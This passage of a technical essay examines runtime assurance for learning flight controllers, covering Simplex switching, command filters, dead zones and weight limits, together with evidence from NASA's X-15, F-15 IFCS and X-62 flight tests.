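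The monitor works out where each learned command could lead before it is applied. The command is safe if e + 0.5·u lies between −0.1 and 0.1, because even the worst push then can't take the error past the limit. Otherwise, the safe controller takes over.

In the previous section, the fast learning rule reached an error of 2.7 degrees per second when the surface came free after five cycles. With the switch, the safe controller takes over at cycle 4, when the learned command would give e + 0.5·u = −0.12. The surface comes free one cycle later, and the error never exceeds 1.5.

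But if the surface stays stuck, the switch was unnecessary. The learned command would have brought the error to −0.2 degrees per second at the next cycle, while the safe controller lets it rise to 1.3 and then slowly towards 2. The monitor cannot predict whether the surface will stay stuck, so it has to allow for both cases.

Learning should also stop while the safe controller is in control. Otherwise, with the error near 0.2, the fast rule would add 0.16 to its correction every cycle. After about six cycles it would have added almost the full travel of the tail, and the aircraft would lurch when the network regained control. The F-15's floating limiter avoided a similar problem by stopping the learning as soon as the limiter began to clip commands.

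Only the safe controller needs a proof that it can recover the aircraft. This helps because, as *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes, finding a Lyapunov function for a learning controller is not easy. The drawback is lost performance. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary switches.

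### Filtering commands, limiting weights and freezing learning

The clipping program in the previous section is a filter, which corrects an unsafe command instead of handing over control. At cycle 4 in the example, the learned command is −0.376 and the nearest safe one is −0.335. If the surface stays stuck, the filtered command brings the error to zero, so the filter barely reduces performance. If the surface comes free, the filter holds the error at 1 degree per second or less until the learned correction has shrunk.

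Filters have their own drawbacks. They have to solve an optimisation problem during operation and can make the command chatter, or jump rapidly back and forth (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*). Simplex is limited mainly by the size of the region in which the safe controller has been proved to work. If the proof covers only half of the region where that controller actually works, the switch takes control away from the network while there is still plenty of margin.

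*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a safety filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. The filter, called Guardrails, used barrier functions to blend the pilot's commands smoothly with those of a backup controller as the aircraft approached a limit. It passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The untrusted commands came from a person rather than a learning network, but the filter works on commands from any source. Even if the 14 test points had been a random sample of real use, passing them all would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 19%.

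Other methods restrict the learning itself. The F-15's configuration files included two of the remedies for drift: dead zones and limits on the weights. Weight limits are useful even when nothing has failed. In piloted simulator tests without a failure, four of the yaw network's weights kept growing throughout, although they stayed far below 1 and switching the network off caused only a slight yaw.

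In *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026), learning is off by default. The monitor calculates T², a measure of how far recent behaviour is from a record of acceptable behaviour, and starts learning only when T² exceeds a threshold. If learning does not bring T² back down, the program estimates a new model of the plant and resets the learned correction to zero. The paper suggests waiting in practice until T² has stayed above the threshold for some time.

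A supervisor can also undo an update. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) does this for ordinary network training by checking each proposed weight change and restoring earlier weights if the change looks harmful. Alarms based on the training error were often false or late, and a separate measurement that the learning algorithm did not use worked better. A separate measurement should also help in flight, since a learning rule may reduce its own measure of error while making something else worse. But restoring the weights does not return the aircraft to the state it was in before the bad commands.

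*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) combines several of these methods in a controller that adds a learned correction to a fixed policy. It stops learning when the error is small, clips the correction, and discards any correction that works against the policy's command overall. It also reduces the correction's influence if the average reward drops or stops improving. The weights stayed bounded in every experiment, but there is no proof that they always will.

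### Recent tests

*RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots whose networks turn camera images and written instructions into movements. One monitor ranked failures well, but a threshold chosen to give a 5% false-alarm rate gave 26.5% in the test. Another had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, yet the estimated drawbacks of acting on its alarms still outweighed the benefits. In more than half of the relevant episodes, every real monitor raised its alarm too late for intervention to be useful.

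*RESCUE* also shows how a monitor can look better than it is. One monitor counted the steps since the robot last made progress. It scored 0.979 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but every failed episode ran for the maximum 220 steps, so an episode's length indicated whether it had failed. Correcting for length lowered the score to 0.637. The F-15 experiments could have a similar weakness, because each failure came at a known moment in a short run and the plots showed a clear difference before and after it.

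Tests of complete fallback systems have gone better. Jäger and colleagues built a Simplex system for a mobile robot following a path. It has several safe controllers instead of one, and determines their recoverable regions during operation based on current conditions. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when a network trained to imitate another controller was driving it.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows that a monitor can fail to improve results if it checks too little. In simulations with a faulty route planner, 44% of missions succeeded with no monitor. With a monitor that checked only the vehicle's immediate safety, 48% succeeded, a difference within the margin of error, even though the monitor switched to the fallback an average of 2.76 times per mission. Violations of restricted zones stayed at 31%, since a car can enter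 a forbidden area without coming close to a collision. A monitor that also predicted how the rest of the mission would go did consistently better.

### Whether the problem has only moved

One can object that Simplex moves the verification problem to other components without making it easier. Someone still has to verify the monitor, the switch, the safe controller and its recoverable region, and a mistake in any of them can be fatal. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) holds that the trusted system must meet the highest standards of trustworthiness because it is the final safeguard.

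The monitor and fallback may be much easier to verify than a learning network. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the purpose is to restrict what the learning controller may do, without making that controller fully verifiable. The proof for the simple aircraft took one line and does not depend on the learning rule, so it remains valid after every update. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) generalizes this argument. If engineers can show before use that the fallback works whenever it starts from an approved situation, the same upper limit on the remaining risk applies to every source of commands the proof covers. The limit is above zero and does not include the chance that the monitor misjudges the situation.

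That chance depends on what the monitor can measure. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses the example of a landing aircraft whose monitor receives only the perceived positions of vehicles on the ground. It defines a cautious monitor as one that never estimates a lower risk than an ideal monitor would from the same observations. Even the ideal monitor can be wrong if its observations are wrong. If the monitor and the learning controller share a faulty gyroscope, both can fail together, so there is good reason to give the monitor its own sensors.

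Some monitors are simple enough to check exhaustively. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) defines a missed alarm as no alarm when the risk is above a threshold, and a false alarm as an alarm when the risk is below a threshold. Given a probabilistic model of the system, a program can check whether a monitor makes either mistake on any sequence of observations up to a certain length.

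The reply is weakest when an aircraft is damaged, which is the case that justifies online learning. If a conventional controller could always recover a damaged aircraft, there would be little need for a network that learns. Damage can shrink the safe controller's recoverable region or remove it. In the example, a push of 0.5 instead of 0.2 would take the safe controller to an error of 5 degrees per second. The F-15 could return to its conventional control laws because software had only simulated the damage and the airframe was intact. For real damage, engineers would need either a fallback whose recoverable region they had calculated for that damage or evidence that handing over control would be safer than letting the network continue.

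## What flight tests of learning controllers showed

NASA flew adaptive controllers decades before it flew neural networks. One of the early flights ended in a fatal crash.

### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up in the air, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. It was the only X-15 with an adaptive flight controller, made by Honeywell. The controller, which had no neural network and stored nothing it had learned, kept the gain of each feedback loop as high as possible. A loop with too much gain begins to oscillate, so the controller monitored the control surfaces for a small, rapid movement and adjusted the gain to keep it small. This allowed high gain in near-vacuum and low gain in thick air without a table of flight conditions.

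Adams's flight was the aircraft's 65th. The controller had been reliable until then, and it had improved handling most during re-entry. According to The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017), the controller made the aircraft oscillate in pitch during Adams's re-entry until aerodynamic forces broke the airframe. The tail surfaces were already moving as fast as their actuators could drive them, and the controller did not lower its gain enough as the air thickened.

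But the oscillation came late in the accident, after the aircraft had gone out of control at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, blame a combination of electrical, instrument and flight-control failures, which affected both the pilot's decisions and the aircraft's motion. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, focus on the controller and reproduce its behaviour in simulation. The two accounts are compatible. The adaptive gain was not the sole cause of the accident, but it probably removed any remaining chance of recovery.

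### Networks without control of the aircraft

The F-15 programme gave its networks authority in stages. In the first flights of 1999, the pre-trained network ran on live flight data, but its outputs went only to recording instruments. It then supplied coefficients to the controller, and the pilot could quickly switch back to the conventional system. Flight International reports 15 flights in four weeks, at altitudes from 16,000 to 34,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0.6 to 1.2.

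The network's weights were fixed, so the magazine is misleading when it describes the software as relearning to fly the aircraft six times a second. Davidson, Bosworth and colleagues (2003) explain in *Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System* that the controller recalculated its gains in flight from the network's coefficients. For an online-learning network, the engineers only collected data to analyse after landing.

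Davidson and colleagues report Level 1 handling, the best of three grades. But the aircraft overshot in pitch, and some pilots found it "a bit sloppy". Engineers identified the cause, the square-nozzle training data, only after the flights.

In the summer of 2003, the online network learned in flight for the first time, still without affecting the controls. The aircraft recorded the network's corrections and sent them to the ground. Williams-Hayes analyses two runs of an automated 15-second manoeuvre that moved the control surfaces at different frequencies so that the software could separate their effects. The first valid estimate of one pitch coefficient arrived after about four seconds.

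The two runs agreed closely on both pitching-moment coefficients. The corrections for the effect of angle of attack, for example, were 0.0025 and 0.0024. But the corrections to two vertical-force coefficients differed by a factor of about two. The team had also stopped estimating 13 of the 26 coefficients, because pilots tend to move several surfaces together and the software could not separate their effects.

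When Williams-Hayes then put the corrections into a simulator, the predicted Cooper-Harper rating improved by more than two points. This is good evidence that the software had found a real error in the pre-trained network. It is weaker evidence about handling, because no pilot had flown with the corrections and the simulation held them fixed, which leaves out whatever might happen while they change.

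### The first flights with authority

NASA replaced this design before letting online learning control the aircraft. In 2006, the second design, which used three small Sigma-Pi networks, changed how the aircraft handled in flight while software simulated two kinds of failure.

The first kind made the aircraft less stable. The aircraft is unstable if its canards stay still, so software normally moves them as the angle of attack changes. Engineers multiplied that movement by a number below 1. With a multiplier of zero the canards stayed still, and with −0.5 they moved half as far as usual in the wrong direction. The second kind froze the left tail surface, either at its trim position (its setting for steady flight) or two or four degrees away from it. A pitch command then produced half the usual pitching and a strong roll.

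Two test pilots rated the aircraft at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75 on eight flights (186 to 193). They held formation with another aircraft and tracked an F-18 through a 3 g turn. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, reports mixed results even for the canard failure. With that failure set at −0.5, the network improved most of Pilot A's ratings. Pilot B's rating for precise formation flying improved from 4 to 2, but his rating for precise side-to-side tracking in the 3 g turn worsened from 3 to 4.

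The frozen tail surface was harder to correct. The table gives the ratings for precise formation flying. Lower ratings are better; those below 4 are Level 1, and a 7 is Level 3.

| Position of frozen surface | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
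| 4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot B's two 7s reflect a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and make its swings larger. During the 3 g turn, both pilots also found the aircraft more prone to such oscillations in pitch with the network on and the surface frozen at trim.

In the first row, Pilot A rated the failure 5 when he first encountered it, but a control-channel fault ended that flight before he could try the network. On a later flight he rated the same failure 3, both with the network off and with it on. Comparing the first rating with the last would credit the network with an improvement from Level 2 to Level 1, although the pilot was the one who had improved. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) found that pilots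 had begun to move the stick diagonally, without noticing, to cancel the unwanted roll. Bomben and colleagues suggest bringing in guest pilots who have not practised on the smaller failures.

The network had some benefits. With the surface frozen two degrees from trim, Pilot A found that the aircraft responded more quickly, and measurements showed about 30% less unwanted roll near the frequency where the aircraft responds most strongly. With the surface frozen at trim, he noticed an improvement after about 30 seconds of formation flying, when the recorded weights also changed, but the pilot of a damaged aircraft might not have that long.

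### How a safeguard blocked useful learning

To explain the roll oscillation, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the weights from the end of each formation task into a mathematical model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. In one of the two bad cases, the main cause was a weight of 0.33 that fed roll commands into the pitch network. Setting it to zero made the roll response look normal again but brought back some of the pitching the weight had suppressed.

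Changing one weight in the roll network from −0.15 to −0.5 restored the desired response with no apparent drawback. The learning rule never made that change because of a dead zone, which stops learning when errors are small. Engineers had set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they saw in simulations of a healthy aircraft. During the formation task, every error reaching that weight was inside the dead zone, even while the aircraft was oscillating in roll.

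Burken, Hanson and colleagues explain in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* why the dead zones had to be so large. One input to each of the pitch and roll networks included the output of the conventional feedback controller, which was calculated from the same error that drove the learning. The learning rule multiplies that input by the error. The two usually had the same sign, so the input's weight tended to grow in one direction, much as the gains drifted in Rohrs's simulations. Delays made this worse, because the network's commands took four or five control cycles to reach the flight computer. Large dead zones and limits on the weights held back the growth, but the dead zones also blocked learning that would have helped.

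### More stability, but no settled weights

Later flights used stronger canard failures. Bosworth measured how far the pitch loop was from instability in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*. The table shows how much the loop's gain could fall before the loop became unstable (converted from decibels) and its phase margin, the extra lag it could tolerate, as an angle.

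| Canard multiplier | Tolerable fall in gain, network off | Tolerable fall in gain, network on | Phase margin, network off | Phase margin, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not flown | 12° | Not flown |

This is the clearest benefit in the F-15 flights, and it does not depend on a pilot's opinion. It was largest where the aircraft needed it most. For the mildest failure, the network arguably made the loop slightly less tolerant of delay. The tolerable delay, calculated by dividing each phase margin by the frequency at which Bosworth measured it, fell from about 0.24 to 0.21 seconds at −0.5 with the network on, but rose from 0.15 to 0.21 seconds at −1.5.

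All the figures with the network on are for an average set of weights during one test manoeuvre, in which the pilot moved the stick back and forth faster and faster. No aircraft could have kept up at the high frequencies, but the learning rule treated the lag as an error to correct. When the pilot repeated the manoeuvre at −1.5, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed its reference model more closely, but the loop's gain also rose, which reduced the margin at high frequencies and could eventually have set the airframe vibrating.

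The learning rule did not measure the stability margin. Bosworth notes that the network would respond to a shrinking margin only after oscillations had started. He suggests including the margin in the learning rule, or relaxing the reference model when the damaged aircraft cannot match it safely.

### The redesigned controller

NASA then revised the controller and flew it again. Burken and colleagues describe five changes:

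- The networks no longer received the feedback controller's output.
- Each axis had a single dead zone instead of a separate one for each input. In roll, it ignored errors below 2 degrees per second.
- The yaw network learned from errors in sideslip angle.
- Learning slowed down during vigorous manoeuvres.
- Every weight shrank slightly at each update unless new errors kept it up.

The fourth change replaced the learning speed G with

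Ĝ = G / (1 + BᵀRB)

where B is the list of network inputs and R sets how much each one counts. With a single input and R = 1, an input of 0.5 divides the learning speed by 1.25, and an input of 3 divides it by 10. A hard pull on the stick, which produces large errors even in a healthy aircraft, therefore has less effect on the weights. The fifth change works like the leak in sigma modification, so it limits drift but makes the network forget.

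With the left tail surface jammed at trim, the pilots banked from side to side. The largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without a network, about the same or worse with the 2006 network, and 7 with the new one. The average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without a network, 5 with the 2006 network and 3 with the new one.

Those averages come from very few ratings. The first two match the averages of the trim row in the earlier table, which are (5 + 3 + 4) / 3 = 4 without the network and (3 + 7) / 2 = 5 with it, counting Pilot B's roll rating. The 4 therefore seems to include Pilot A's first encounter with the failure, without which it would be 3.5. Burken and colleagues say that a definitive rating would need more data. The smaller tracking errors are better evidence, although a pilot never moves the stick exactly the same way twice.

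NASA redesigned the controller after the flights exposed faults, so the new results show that the agency could correct known faults. They are weaker evidence of how the controller would handle a failure nobody had tuned it for. Bomben and colleagues had already acknowledged that the 2006 version needed a great deal of tuning in the simulator, which "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

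### Which checks found which problems

Before the redesigned controller flew, engineers ran the same test case through the original design model, the automatically generated code and the flight hardware connected to a simulator. According to Larson and colleagues, the hardware results could never exactly match the others because the aircraft's data bus reduced 64-bit numbers to 16 bits, so the engineers set an acceptable tolerance. They fixed some faults by changing configuration files and left minor ones in place, with procedures to work around them.

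Different checks caught different kinds of problem on the F-15:

| Check | Problems it exposed |
|---|---|
| Simulation | The first monitor allowed a runaway command to reach 10.5 g; some yaw weights kept growing without a failure |
| Flight hardware connected to a simulator | The cockpit controls and displays differed from their specification |
| Monitoring during flights | The floating limiter switched the network off in a few aggressive manoeuvres; engineers had to adjust the structural-load model against measured loads |
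| Flight and later analysis | The wrong nozzle data; canard failures milder than predicted; roll oscillation; weights that did not settle |

The simulator predicted the aircraft's motion well when engineers knew what the pilot would do. Larson and colleagues fed it the stick movements from one flight of the redesigned controller, and the simulated aircraft closely matched the real one. But replaying known stick movements cannot predict how pilots will adapt to a failure. In 2006 the pilots had adapted in ways that affected both their ratings and the data from which the network learned.

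The load model shows why a monitor needs flight testing too. Engineers first wanted to run it on board, but it needed too much memory, so they used it in the control room. After the flights, they concluded that the model would not have been accurate enough for an onboard monitor, and every correction would have meant changing and retesting flight-control software.

The X-15's ground tests during development revealed trouble with actuator speed limits and structural resonance, but they did not prevent the oscillation on the last flight, which came after a loss of control and a combination of other failures.

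### Simpler controllers and agents trained on the ground

In the early 2010s, NASA tried a simpler approach on an F/A-18. It added a small number of adjustable gains to a conventional controller and tested three versions of increasing complexity to find out how much adaptation a damaged aircraft needs. The gains changed in flight, as on the F-15, and the aircraft could return to its standard control laws. Fewer gains make a controller easier to analyse but limit the kinds of damage it can correct.

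The X-62A, the modified F-16 later used to test the Guardrails filter, began flying machine-learning agents in December 2022 under a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The agents had been trained by reinforcement learning in simulators to manoeuvre against another aircraft. Developers altered more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code between flights over the course of 21 flights, but the agents did not learn in the air, so each retrained version was a new fixed controller. Safety pilots on board could take over.

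That makes it difficult to estimate a single failure rate from the flights. Twenty-one flights without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 13%, but only if the controller stayed the same and the flights were a random sample of its intended use. A safety pilot also affects what counts as a failure, because if the pilot takes over early, nobody learns whether the agent would have recovered.

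The 2026 hardware trials used a vibrating beam and a mobile robot, which are much less dangerous than aircraft. Only the beam's controller learned during operation. The robot's network had finished training beforehand, so its trial tested the fallback system but not online learning.

### How far a few supervised flights can go

A single flight can disprove a claim, and Pilot B's two roll ratings of 7 showed that the 2006 network did not always improve handling. Flights can also check a simulator, as they did when the canard failures turned out milder than expected. But eight flights are far too few to estimate how often a rare fault occurs, especially with the same two pilots.

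The safety precautions for the F-15 flights also kept the pilots away from the conditions that matter most. The 2006 tests excluded tail positions more than four degrees from trim, because switching the network off there could have jolted the aircraft too violently. For the same reason, the pilots flew farther from the other aircraft than usual when in formation. The cockpit menus allowed about 450 configurations, and the team tested a small subset of them. Each failure also involved preparation that real damage would not have allowed: pilots or engineers chose it in advance, engaging the system took up to 14 switch and button presses, and the control room confirmed every selection.
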